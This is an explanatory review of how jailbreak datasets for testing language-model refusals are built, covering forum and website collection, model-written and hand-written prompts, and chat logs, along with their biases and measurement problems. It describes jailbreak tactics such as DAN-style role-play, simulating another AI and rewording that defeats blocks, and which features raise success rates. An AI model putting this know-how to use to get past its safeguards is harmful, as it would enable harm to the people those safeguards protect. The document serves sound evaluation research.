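# Where jailbreak datasets come from: web collection, model-written prompts and hand-written prompts, and the bias each brings

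## What does a jailbreak dataset contain, and where do its prompts come from?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. After a model's initial training, developers usually give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse certain requests, such as help with a burglary or a message meant to harass someone. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a prompt so that the model complies anyway. Researchers test how reliably models refuse by using jailbreak datasets, which are collections of these prompts, often thousands of them.

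The term "jailbreak dataset" covers collections of two kinds of text, harmful requests and jailbreak prompts. A harmful request plainly asks for content that a model ought to refuse, with nothing added to get past the refusal. A jailbreak prompt wraps or rewords a harmful request to get the model to answer it. As a harmless example, suppose a cinema chain forbids its chatbot to give away the ending of a film. "How does the film end?" stands in for the harmful request. The jailbreak prompt is a paragraph that casts the chatbot as a retired projectionist reminiscing about the last reel, with the same question at the end. The question can be asked without the paragraph, and the paragraph would work just as well with a different question, such as who the murderer is.

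Harmful questions and jailbreak prompts are easy to separate, so researchers often collect them separately and then pair every question with every prompt. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) combines 100 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak prompts to make a test set of 2,000 items, and 217 questions with the same 20 prompts to make another of 4,340. The larger set still contains only 217 questions and 20 jailbreak prompts, so the item count is a poor guide to variety.

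*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) relies on the same separation when it labels data. It keeps a request's label when a wrapper is added, on the ground that the request is equally harmful either way. That is reasonable for wrappers, but some jailbreaks alter the request itself. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies, lists methods that keep the request's aim but change its text by swapping sensitive words for euphemisms, translating or encoding it, or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. The survey's own collection, JailbreakDB, pools 445,752 prompts from 48 sources under the single label "jailbreak", and a separate column records whether each prompt uses an evasion technique or is just a raw harmful request. Many older collections have no such column, so readers have to work out which kind of prompt they contain.

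### How a test uses the prompts

A test starts from a list of harmful requests. The researcher sends each one to the target model, the model under test, either as it stands or combined with a jailbreak prompt. The model answers. A judge then decides whether the answer contains the harmful content; the judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a second language model or a classifier trained for the job. The usual summary of the outcome is the attack success rate:

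attack success rate = (prompts for which the target model gives the harmful answer) ÷ (all prompts in the test set)

If a model gives the harmful answer to 30 prompts out of 200, the success rate is 15%. When the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, the researcher sets a threshold and counts the answers above it. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak research, describes this variant. It also helps to run the requests without the jailbreak first, because the jailbreak isn't responsible for successes on requests the target model already answers.

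The success rate depends on how the answers are judged as well as on the model. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had people score 1,361 answers from 0 to 1 for how far the jailbreak had worked, then compared automatic judges with the human scores. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, because many answers contain neither a refusal nor useful information. Hong and colleagues ran the same saved answers from one attack twice through the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a standard test set. When the classifier received the full jailbreak prompt with each answer, it marked 83% to 94% of them as harmful, depending on which model had helped to write the attack. When it received the original request instead, it marked only 3% to 18% as harmful.

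Hong and colleagues therefore treat every result as depending on the target model, the attack, any defence, the sample of prompts and the judge. A dataset's origin affects the sample of prompts. Measuring that effect requires holding the other four factors fixed, which comparisons between papers seldom do.

### Three routes into a dataset

Researchers collect prompts from the web, instruct a language model to generate them, or have people write them. On the web, they use search engines, forums or social media to find text that other people have posted. When they use a model, they often show it a few seed prompts as examples first. Handwritten prompts come from the researchers themselves, experts or paid crowdworkers.

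Jailbreak prompts are collected from the web more often than harmful requests are. Souly and colleagues report that existing sets of harmful requests were generated by a language model, written by humans, or selected from earlier sets, and they do not list the web as a source. The jailbreak methods they tested came from social media, earlier papers, and a website devoted to sharing jailbreaks. This difference is unsurprising, since people have more reason to post a trick that works than a bare question that a chatbot refuses.

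Mao and colleagues sort jailbreak datasets by the same three sources, which they call search engine retrieval, automatic or model generation, and handmade data. They also sort them by format, into questions, instructions, and harmful sentences or images. Their examples show that datasets rarely come from a single source. For SafeBench, GPT-4 wrote 500 questions and people filtered them. SAP began with handwritten prompts, which GPT-3.5 expanded to 1,600. The text in TriJail was partly picked by hand and partly found through web searches.

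In the survey, Mao and colleagues also argue that each source has a weakness. They say that web data are rigid and homogeneous, that model-written data have low toxicity because safety training constrains the models that write them, and that writing prompts by hand takes a lot of time and requires both subject knowledge and a talent for thinking like an attacker. These claims are plausible and often repeated in the field, but Mao and colleagues offer no measurements to support them, so for now they are hypotheses.

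*SafetyPrompts*, a systematic review by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues from the 2025 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, is the best source for numbers. It covers 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, the earliest from June 2018, with a cutoff of 17 December 2024.

| How the prompts came about | Datasets | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand, mostly by the authors of the dataset | 70 | 144 (all) |
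| Human-written templates, expanded by combination | 26 | 144 (all) |
| Written entirely by a language model | 21 | 102 released since 2023 |
| Sampled wholly or partly from older datasets | 10 | 43 published in 2023 |
| Sampled wholly or partly from older datasets | 34 | 59 published in 2024 |

The review covers all of language model safety, and only 13 of its datasets, all since August 2023, are designed to get unsafe answers from safety-trained models through elaborate prompting. The table overstates the role of templates in jailbreak work, because 16 of the 26 template datasets measure social bias. Without the bias datasets, templates account for 10 out of 111. The table also counts datasets, not prompts. Datasets with fewer than about a thousand entries tend to be hand-written, while those above 100,000 tend to come from templates or models, so hand-written text makes up a far smaller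 share of the total volume than of the datasets (70 out of 144). The table has no row for web collection because the review gives no count for it. The closest finding is that very few datasets contain natural conversations between users and models. The review's cutoff is now almost two years old, which matters most for the model-written share, because Röttger and colleagues describe model-written datasets as a growing trend.

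The share of new datasets that reuse older ones rose from 23% in 2023 to 58% in 2024. This matters because a new dataset that draws on an old one takes on any skew the old one had, under a new name. Researchers have reused prompts since the field began. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested models on 32 prompts, 16 from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from a crowdsourced collection of red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The paper also used a second set of prompts written by GPT-4.

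Pools have since grown much larger. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* combines 69,454 harmful requests from 13 public sources, but 48,429 of them come from WildJailbreak, so about 70% of the requests share any biases particular to that dataset. Sets that researchers report side by side can also overlap. *SAFETYEDIT* (2026) dropped nine of 200 HarmBench requests because they also occurred in JailbreakBench, another standard set.

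So much copying can make a prompt's origin hard to establish. *DecipherGuard* (2025), a paper on guardrails (separate classifiers that screen prompts or answers for harm), uses the Forbidden Questions set as its example of human-written prompts from online sources. Souly and colleagues describe the same set as written by a language model. A researcher who relied on such labels to compare human and machine writing could classify the same questions as either.

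### What a good harmful request needs

Souly and colleagues judge harmful requests by several criteria, four of which matter wherever the requests come from. A request should be answerable, distinct from the others in the set, and similar to what a real misuser would ask. Current models should also reliably refuse it when it arrives without a jailbreak.

Near-duplicates and unanswerable requests both distort the attack success rate. Near-duplicates, prompts that ask for the same thing in almost the same words, give one topic extra weight. In AdvBench, a popular model-written set, 24 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so a model's weakness on that topic is counted 24 times. When a request can't be answered, the judge has nothing to check the response against and may count a fluent invention as a success. Souly and colleagues found one medical question that asked for a diagnosis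 from "these symptoms" without listing any. They also found a prompt in a hand-written set that asked for classified information about nuclear weapons, which no model is likely to have seen.

Requests that models do not reliably refuse inflate the measured jailbreak success rate. One dataset included a question about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answered it. If a model answers ten such requests in a set of a hundred and the judge counts the answers as harmful, the success rate is at least 10% even without a jailbreak.

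Realism is the hardest of the four to verify, since few people have a good sample of what misusers type. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examines it by counting the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench. It finds an unusual number of triggering cues, which are words or phrases that sound plainly harmful and can set off a refusal by themselves, and argues that even unskilled criminals rarely write so incriminatingly. Anyone can repeat the count, but word frequencies in two test sets cannot establish how criminals write. Realism also depends on the kind of user a prompt is meant to represent. Röttger and colleagues argue that elaborate jailbreaks may match the behaviour of a sophisticated attacker but do not represent vulnerable people who come to harm with no malicious intent.

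The criteria can also conflict. Souly and colleagues kept only requests that the latest models from the major providers refused. If those models react partly to wording, this filter favours requests worded in an obviously harmful way, and a careful misuser would avoid such wording. They also required that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. This makes answers easy to grade and keeps dangerous knowledge out of published results, but it probably excludes the requests whose answers would do the most damage.

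### Severity and overtness

That last trade-off involves severity and overtness, which discussions of these datasets tend to blur. Severity is how much harm a full answer to the request could do, and overtness is how obvious the wording makes a harmful purpose. A request for help with an "evil criminal scheme" to steal a colleague's sandwich is very overt, but answering it would do almost no harm. A dry technical question about a dangerous pathogen, phrased like a student's query, may have very high severity even though nothing in its wording signals a harmful purpose.

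Severity and overtness can vary independently because severity depends on what the answer would let someone do, while overtness depends on how the question is worded. A writer can remove every alarming word from a request without reducing the possible harm, or add lurid language to a trivial request and make it look dangerous. A model that refuses mainly on vocabulary would then do well on the sandwich request and badly on the pathogen request, and it would appear safe on a test set of overt, trivial requests.

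Mao and colleagues claim that model-written prompts have low toxicity, but "toxicity" can refer to a dangerous subject or a hostile tone. Elsewhere in the same survey, they describe Perspective API, which automatically rates text for toxicity, insult and hatefulness. Such scores depend on how a text sounds, so a low score on a set of model-written requests could mean that the model avoided dangerous subjects, or only that it wrote about them politely.

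## Why do prompts collected from search engines and forums resemble one another?

Mao and colleagues claim that web data are homogeneous but give no figures. Other researchers have measured one kind of web text, the jailbreak prompts that people shared on forums and prompt websites in 2023, and their results only partly support the claim. Most of those prompts use the same few tricks, but far fewer share the same wording, and some of the similarity comes from how researchers chose and cleaned the prompts.

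### How researchers collect prompts from the web

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and classified 1,405 of them (9.3%) as jailbreak prompts.

To collect prompts, Shen and colleagues ranked Reddit's forums by how many posts contained the word "ChatGPT" and chose three: a general one, one for sharing prompts and one for sharing jailbreaks. On Discord, a chat platform made up of separate servers, they searched a directory for the same word, inspected the 20 servers with the most members and kept six that had channels for prompts. They added three websites where people publish prompts (AIPRM, FlowGPT and JailbreakChat) and two existing datasets of prompts from ordinary users.

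Collectors then have to separate the prompts from everything else. The three subreddits held 168,687 posts, including news, feedback and forum rules, and Shen and colleagues extracted only 1,055 prompts from them. They filtered the posts by users' tags, then ran scripts that detect the usual layout of a shared prompt. Two of the researchers independently reviewed what the scripts had extracted. For the most part, the platforms' users also decided what counted as a jailbreak.

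| Platform | What counted as a jailbreak prompt | All prompts | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit (3 subreddits) | Posts with a jailbreak tag, plus every prompt in the jailbreak subreddit | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord (6 servers) | Posts with tags such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass" | 1,106 | 469 |
| Websites (3) | A "jailbreak" tag or keyword, plus every prompt on JailbreakChat | 12,763 | 509 |
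| Open datasets (2) | The researchers' own reading | 216 | 2 |

To check the labels, three people each judged a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 regular ones. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.925. This doesn't measure how often they disagreed with the tags, which a user of the dataset would want to know.

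Many collectors remove near-duplicates as a last step. Shen and colleagues don't describe doing this, and the counts for their 14 sources add up to exactly the total of 1,405, so a prompt posted on two platforms probably counts twice. This suits their purpose of tracing how prompts spread, but anyone who reuses the collection as a test set also gets the copies.

A small group of accounts also supplied a disproportionate share of the collection. Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts, 803 shared at least one jailbreak prompt, and 632 of those shared only one. But 28 accounts kept posting jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. Those 28 were 3.5% of the 803 accounts and supplied about 250 prompts, or 18% of the collection. The most prolific account posted 36 across three Discord servers.

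The study's harmful requests, by contrast, came from GPT-4, which wrote 30 questions for each of 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. The researchers reviewed the questions, which make up the Forbidden Questions set. Souly and colleagues were therefore right about the set's origin, and *DecipherGuard* was wrong.

### JailbreakChat and the smaller collections

JailbreakChat was a website where people uploaded jailbreak prompts for others to try. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes how the site worked. An uploaded prompt appeared after a brief vetting, and logged-in users could vote it up or down and change their vote later. The page ranked prompts by net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), so new visitors saw the most popular ones first. Net votes also gave a rough running record of which prompts people thought worked.

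One early collection came entirely from this site. For *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) checked by hand which prompts posted there by 27 April 2023 were meant to get around ChatGPT's safety mechanisms. To guarantee diversity, they kept all 78 that qualified, but the collection could be no more varied than the site itself.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, searched more widely and collected 448 prompts from FlowGPT, JailbreakChat, GitHub, Reddit and Discord. Their crawler skipped prompts with negative votes because they took a low rating to mean that a prompt didn't work. They then checked the prompts by hand and removed duplicates, but deliberately kept every version of well-known prompts that had been revised several times.

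These collections share much of their source material. Shen and colleagues took 79 prompts from JailbreakChat, Liu and colleagues took 78, and Piet and colleagues later recovered 76 from archived copies of the site. Those three lists almost certainly contain mostly the same texts. Yu and colleagues crawled the same site, two of the same subreddits and two Discord communities with the same names. When two of these studies reach the same conclusion about web jailbreaks, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate sources.

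### How alike are the prompts?

The answer depends on whether one compares the prompts' wording or the trick they use. Shen and colleagues compared the wording of every pair of their 1,405 jailbreak prompts. They calculated a similarity score from Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. They linked any two prompts with a similarity above 0.5, then used an algorithm that looks for densely linked groups to sort the prompts into "communities" with similar text.

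It found 131 communities, about nine in ten of which had fewer than nine prompts, and examined the 11 larger ones in detail. The oldest and most widely spread community contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants. DAN is short for "do anything now", and the original prompt tells ChatGPT to play a character that ignores its rules.

Only 0.457% of all pairs, or about 4,500 out of 986,310, passed the 0.5 threshold. This rules out a collection made up of near-copies of a single text, but families of variants could still be common, because most pairs in a large collection join members of different families. If all 1,405 prompts fell into 131 families of equal size, and every prompt closely resembled the others in its family, only about 0.7% of pairs would pass.

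The prompts look much more alike when people classify them by method. Yu and colleagues sorted their 448 prompts into five categories, and 359 (80%) fell into two: 218 asked the model to simulate another AI system, and 141 asked it to play a role or act out an imagined scene. Only 10 relied on disguising the purpose of the request, for example as research or a joke. In the collection of 78, Liu and colleagues found that 76 used some form of pretending, and 77.6% used nothing else. Judging by the number of test runs they report for each method, 70 of the 78 gave ChatGPT a character to play.

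These percentages depend on how broadly the researchers define their categories. Liu and colleagues' "pretending" category includes role-play, assumed responsibility and mock experiments, and because it fits 97% of the prompts, it does little to distinguish them. The two teams also classify prompts that ask ChatGPT to imitate a more powerful model differently, Yu and colleagues as simulation and Liu and colleagues as "privilege escalation". Still, both teams read the prompts one by one and found that make-believe dominates.

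A third comparison, by meaning, supports the same conclusion. Shen and colleagues used a language model to convert each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, then plotted all the prompts on a map. Most jailbreak prompts were close to ordinary prompts about games, players and stories. Many of these ordinary prompts were harmless requests for ChatGPT to play a character. So web jailbreaks resemble one another partly because they use role-play, which was already popular among people who share prompts.

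### Where the sameness comes from

Prompts collected from search engines and forums resemble one another because of both how researchers search and what users write. Researchers narrow the topic when they choose their search terms. Shen and colleagues found their Reddit and Discord communities by searching for "ChatGPT", so the prompts there were unsurprisingly aimed at ChatGPT. On FlowGPT, where users had to state which model a prompt was for, the researchers collected every prompt with a jailbreak tag, whatever the model. About 90% of those jailbreak prompts targeted GPT-3.5 and another 3% targeted GPT-4. The focus on ChatGPT therefore reflects what people were attacking in 2023 at least as much as it reflects the keyword.

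For harmful requests, the choice of forum may matter more. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (Cui, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is unusual in looking for such requests on the web. Its dataset combines discussions crawled from subreddits about crime and legal advice with material from AdvBench, the model-written set. A forum about crime will mostly supply requests about the crimes its members discuss. It is hard to tell how strongly this shaped the dataset, because the published breakdown groups the 319 requests by topic and doesn't separate Reddit from AdvBench.

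Popularity narrows the selection further. Shen and colleagues looked only at the largest Discord servers, Yu and colleagues dropped prompts with negative votes, and JailbreakChat put the favourites at the top of the page. A collector who keeps only widely shared prompts will miss many effective ones. When Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from the smaller communities on GPT-3.5, the average attack success rate was 64%, against 69% for prompts from the 11 large communities, and 16 of the 129 succeeded more than 95% of the time. The test compared communities by size rather than prompts by votes, so it doesn't show that downvoted prompts work.

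Whether a tilt towards popular prompts counts as bias depends on what the dataset is for. Piet and colleagues included it deliberately, to imitate the prompts a company might receive each day. They assumed that a novice picks a prompt with a probability proportional to its net votes, while an experienced user follows the prompts that are gaining votes fastest. They drew ten prompts a day for ten months from JailbreakChat's 76 and paired each draw with a different harmful request, which gave them 3,000 jailbreak prompts. Only records of real conversations could show whether users choose this way. If they do, the repetition is realistic, and a test set without it would understate how often popular prompts turn up. But testing how many different tricks a model can resist requires a set in which each trick appears about equally often.

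Prompts resemble one another partly because users copy them from site to site. Most posts carry a date, so Shen and colleagues could trace this spread. The first DAN prompt in their data appeared on one subreddit on 8 January 2023, and variants had reached other subreddits or Discord channels by 9 February. Prompts usually reached prompt websites last, on average 23 days after Reddit or Discord. Communities with more than nine prompts spanned an average of seven sources and 24 accounts, compared with two sources and two accounts for the small ones.

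Some prompts spread slowly or not at all, however. Two of the 11 large communities appeared only on FlowGPT. Another took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because the people sharing it had asked others not to post it publicly and draw attention to it. A researcher who crawls only public pages will therefore tend to get the prompts that their authors were willing to make public, and will get the others late.

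People also have good reason to post variants of a prompt that worked. OpenAI kept blocking well-known jailbreaks, and Shen and colleagues found that light rewording often made a blocked prompt work again. Liu and colleagues tested four numbered versions of DAN on the same questions. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, versions 7.0 and 8.6 in 196 and 197, and version 9.0 in all 200. They conclude that users revised the prompt to stay ahead of OpenAI's blocks. That is likely, but three of the four versions have the same recorded creation date, 25 February 2023, so we can't tell from the data when each was written or what it was written in response to.

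Other variants differ only in the name of the fictional AI. Yu and colleagues remark that this is true of many DAN-type prompts, which work about equally well. They tested this on a different prompt, one of the most effective in their collection. Replacing the AI character's name made little difference, but removing the passages about the character's lack of ethics, or those about never refusing, cut the success rate by almost half. Because the researchers kept every variant, some of the 448 prompts are essentially the same prompt with a different name.

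Tags seem likely to narrow a collection too, because a user who tags a post "jailbreak" already has an idea of what a jailbreak looks like. But Piet and colleagues' relabelling of the data from *Do Anything Now* suggests that entries marked as jailbreaks are still mixed. They started from 3,219 such entries, more than twice the 1,405 in the original paper, so they presumably used a different release or applied different filters. Removing duplicates left 2,674, of which 1,036 were long role-play stories, all from FlowGPT, written to get explicit content and unusable with any other request. After further sorting, only about 900, roughly a third of the 2,674, were jailbreak prompts that could be combined with an arbitrary harmful request.

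So the tagged set included many prompts that a stricter reader would leave out. This is consistent with the high agreement in the original check, because a role-play written to obtain forbidden content is a jailbreak on a looser definition. But it means that a large part of this release resembles other prompts because one website attracted many people who wanted the same kind of story. The opposite error, missing effective prompts because nobody tagged them, is harder to measure. When Shen and colleagues read through two datasets without tags, they found two jailbreak prompts among 216.

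Cleaning can remove variety from collected prompts. Cui and colleagues simplified their harmful requests into short commands, each with a verb and an object, and then discarded those that scored below 0.9 for toxicity on OpenAI's moderation model. The finished requests therefore all have the same grammatical form and high toxicity scores from one classifier. In the terms used earlier, this filter selects for overtness. Piet and colleagues made a smaller change of this kind when they added a short connecting phrase and a placeholder to the end of each reusable prompt, to match the style of the JailbreakChat prompts.

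### What this implies for search engines

The collections described so far started from named forums and websites, so they show how similar the material from those places is. The claim that prompts found through search engines are similar is based on reports from people who build datasets, such as Mao and colleagues, and on how searching works. The researcher's query fixes the topic, the search engine puts well-known pages first, and the researcher probably reads only the first few. If those pages have copied their prompts from one another, ten results may contain two or three distinct prompts.

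The forum data support one step in that process, since popular prompts did spread from site to site, but we can't use them to measure how strong the effect is in search results. Search engines also cover blogs, news articles and academic papers, which might add some variety or might just contain more copies of DAN.

### Removing near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to delete. Near-duplicates require a measure of similarity and a decision about how much similarity is too much. Cui and colleagues used normalized compression distance, which relies on the fact that compression programs save space by storing repeated strings only once. If two texts have a lot in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them alone. With C(x) as the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) as the compressed size of the two texts joined together, the distance is:

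NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) ÷ max(C(x), C(y))

A value near 0 means that the second text adds almost nothing to the first, and a value near 1 means that they share almost nothing. Suppose two recipes compress to 100 and 120 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 150 bytes, the distance is (150 − 100) ÷ 120, or about 0.42. If it compresses to 190 bytes, the distance is 0.75. Cui and colleagues treated texts with a distance below 0.6 as near-duplicates and kept one from each group, so they would have dropped one recipe at 0.42 and kept both at 0.75.

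The method takes little compute and needs no trained model, but it compares strings of characters rather than meanings. "How do I bake bread?" and "What are the steps for making a loaf?" mean the same thing but share hardly any text. Cui and colleagues introduce the step as a remedy for entries that word the same request differently, such as AdvBench's 24 bomb-making requests. Compression will catch those that reuse a phrase, but it may well miss true paraphrases, which waste just as much space in a test set. Their description of the collection gives no count from before this step, so readers can't tell from it how repetitive the Reddit material was.

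Jailbreak prompts are long, averaging about 555 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Shen and colleagues' data, and two of them can share a long stock passage but differ in the one instruction that makes the jailbreak work. A strict threshold for removing duplicates would merge such a pair and lose the useful difference, while a lenient one would keep dozens of prompts that differ only in the character's name. Yu and colleagues chose a lenient threshold for completeness, which is reasonable in a study of how jailbreaks work. In a test set, however, it gives the most weight to the prompt revised most often.

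### Do defences catch these prompts easily?

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, ACL 2025) tested 17 jailbreak methods on nine models using 160 harmful questions, then repeated the tests with eight defences in place. It concludes that human-made jailbreak prompts lack diversity and that defences catch them easily. This is roughly what we would expect if web prompts are as alike as their critics say, because a defence that recognises a few of them should then recognise most of the rest.

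One of the defences, a small guardrail from Meta called Prompt-Guard, cut the attack success rate of every human-made prompt in the study to zero. It also cut the rates of four automated methods that use human-made jailbreaks as seeds to zero or nearly zero, including the strongest method in the study, which fell from 87% to zero. The rates of PAIR and TAP, two automated methods that don't need such seeds, fell only from 64% to 56% and from 65% to 59%. This is what one would expect if prompts built from human-made jailbreaks kept recognisable features of those jailbreaks.

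However, the human-made group contained only the three prompts with the most votes on JailbreakChat. Without any defence, two of them succeeded 43% of the time on average, compared with 42% for the same questions with no jailbreak. On Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the three prompts succeeded at most 2% of the time, while the plain questions succeeded 39% of the time. Adding a jailbreak made these models more likely to refuse, which suggests that they had learned to recognise it.

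That result could be due to the prompts' fame as easily as to their similarity. Developers are most likely to have seen and trained against the top three prompts on a well-known jailbreak website, and a completely original prompt would fare no better if enough people had upvoted it. Testing obscure prompts of the same kind would help separate the two explanations. Shen and colleagues came close to this when they reran their prompts on the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in November 2023. The average success rate fell from 69% to 10% for prompts from large communities, and from 64% to 16% for those from small ones. Since little-known prompts also lost most of their effect, fame can't be the whole explanation, and OpenAI's new safeguard was probably responding to features that many families of prompts share. Three prompts from the small communities still succeeded more than 80% of the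 time, though, compared with 48% for the best prompt from the large communities.

Catching jailbreaks is also weak evidence that a defence works unless it lets ordinary prompts through, and web jailbreaks closely resemble harmless role-play. Piet and colleagues therefore set Prompt-Guard to flag no more than 1% of ordinary prompts by mistake when they tested it on their own benchmark, whose jailbreaks come mostly from JailbreakChat and the relabelled forum data. It missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks, even though most of them came from only 76 texts. A miss rate of zero is therefore too optimistic an estimate for human-made prompts in general.

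## Do records of real conversations give a truer sample?

Web collections contain only the prompts that somebody chose to publish. In *JailbreakHunter*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that these collections miss the working jailbreaks that malicious users keep to themselves. They propose searching chat logs, which record what people typed to a chatbot and what it answered.

Conversation logs contain a lot that people don't publish. But harmful prompts make up only a few percent of the logs, and researchers find them with automatic classifiers, so the resulting datasets leave out the kinds of harmful prompts that the classifiers miss. Researchers have measured these gaps directly. They have also measured some of the ways users of free research chatbots differ from other users, but they have no reliable count of how many harmful prompts come from people who mean harm.

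### What people type but don't post

Much of this research draws on two public logs. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations that people had with 25 language models on the researchers' free website between April and August 2023. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected slightly more than a million conversations by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their transcripts published. Neither service required an account.

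Zhao and colleagues also ran OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier for unsafe text, on several datasets. It flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. A gap this large suggests that people rarely share their harmful conversations, though the three groups of users surely differ in other ways too.

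A log also shows how often people use each prompt, which a forum can't. According to Zhao and colleagues, many jailbreak prompts in WildChat are exact copies of texts circulating online. The seven most prominent appear 9,845 times, so a raw log can be as repetitive as a forum. "Do Anything Now" had the most users (531) but the lowest success rate, 16%, while the other six succeeded between 38% and 71% of the time. This fits Piet and colleagues' assumption that novices choose jailbreaks by popularity. The success rates are rough because an answer counted as a success only if one of two toxicity classifiers flagged it.

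### Three ways to extract the harmful prompts

Zheng and colleagues used the simplest method. They ran OpenAI's moderation tool on every message and marked a conversation as unsafe if the tool flagged any message in it, whether from the user or the model. This marked 54,427 conversations, about 5% of the total. The tool reported five categories (sexual, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm), none of which covers a calmly worded request for help with fraud or hacking. Of the marked conversations, 62% fell into the sexual category.

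From this material, Zheng and colleagues built a small safety test of 50 jailbreak conversations, the top five attempts from each of ten models. They sent these to six models and used the moderation tool again to judge the answers. Attack success rates ranged from 16% for Llama 2 to 74% for Alpaca, with GPT-4 at 34%. With only 50 conversations, each one moves the rate by two percentage points. Reusing the tool is a bigger problem, because a kind of harm it doesn't detect is unlikely to enter the test, and the tool wouldn't flag that harm in a model's answer either.

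Luong, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, selected prompts by the answers they had received. They took the first prompt and answer from each conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M and filtered them by running the answers through HateBERT, a classifier built on posts from controversial Reddit communities, which left 6,571 prompts. Five open models then answered each prompt, and Perspective API scored the new answers for six qualities such as insult, profanity and threat. The researchers kept the 1,000 prompts that ranked highest on each quality. Many prompts ranked in the top 1,000 for several qualities, so the final dataset, TET, has 2,546 prompts.

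The abstract describes the prompts as "manually crafted", but it was users who wrote them, and the researchers filtered them. Selecting prompts by their answers can catch a polite prompt that draws out abuse, which a filter on prompts would probably miss. But it discards every prompt that the original model refused, and it favours hostile language over dangerous information, because Perspective API rates how a text sounds.

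Luong and colleagues report that TET draws much more toxic responses from models than ToxiGen, a model-written dataset, even when the prompts are about equally toxic. ChatGPT's average toxicity score was 24.4 on TET and 5.3 on a sample from ToxiGen. But the researchers chose the TET prompts because other models had answered them toxically, and the ToxiGen prompts were not filtered this way. The gap may be due to the filtering, so it doesn't show that real prompts are more effective than model-written ones. TET also still contains some repetition, including 97 prompts built on a single jailbreak template.

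The third project, *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024), looked for the individual tricks, or tactics, that a jailbreak prompt combines, such as role-play or passing a request off as humour. The researchers started with the single-turn conversations (one prompt and one answer) that OpenAI's tool had flagged in both public logs. They sent the prompts to a model with light safety training and kept those whose answers the guardrail Llama Guard classified as harmful. They read about 200 of the prompts and identified 35 tactics by hand, then had GPT-4 search all 16,854 prompts for these tactics and new ones.

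GPT-4 recorded 105,438 uses of a tactic in the logged prompts. Grouping similar tactics reduced these to 5,688 distinct ones, compared with 510 from the 666 prompts in Shen and colleagues' forum collection. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the logs contain a richer set of tactics. They may well be right, but they found 11 times as many tactics in 25 times as many prompts. New tactics become rarer as a sample grows, so neither the totals nor the number of distinct tactics per prompt can be compared fairly. A fair comparison would count the distinct tactics in 666 randomly chosen log prompts. The average forum prompt used slightly more tactics than the average logged one, 6.6 against 6.3.

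The count also depends on how consistently GPT-4 names tactics. LMSYS-Chat-1M yielded 2,526 distinct tactics and WildChat 3,903, which add up to 6,429. The combined total is 5,688, so only about 740 seem to occur in both logs. Either each log holds many tactics that the other lacks, or GPT-4 described the same tactic in different words and the grouping failed to merge the descriptions. We can't tell which from the published totals.

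### How much do the classifiers miss?

All three projects relied on off-the-shelf classifiers, and *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested the same tools on very similar data. Its 10,166 prompts came from the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot that also supplied conversations to LMSYS-Chat-1M. Four researchers labelled the prompts by hand, except those that Perspective API gave a very low score. In a trial, this shortcut missed only one of 48 toxic prompts. Overall, 7.10% of the prompts were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreak prompts.

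| Classifier | Share of toxic prompts it found | Share of jailbreak prompts it found | Share of its flags that were correct | Where researchers used it to select prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 11.7% | 10.5% | 84.3% | LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildTeaming |
| Perspective API | 2.7% | 1.2% | 90.9% | TET, second step |
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 60.5% | 6.3% | TET, first step |

OpenAI's tool was usually right when it flagged a prompt, but it missed almost nine in ten toxic prompts. HateBERT found most of them, but about 15 of every 16 prompts it flagged were harmless. These rates don't apply exactly to the three projects, since Luong and colleagues ran their classifiers on answers, and OpenAI has updated its tool since early 2023. Still, Zheng and colleagues found harmful conversations that the tool had missed, and they expected the harmful share of their log to be higher than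 the 5% it flagged.

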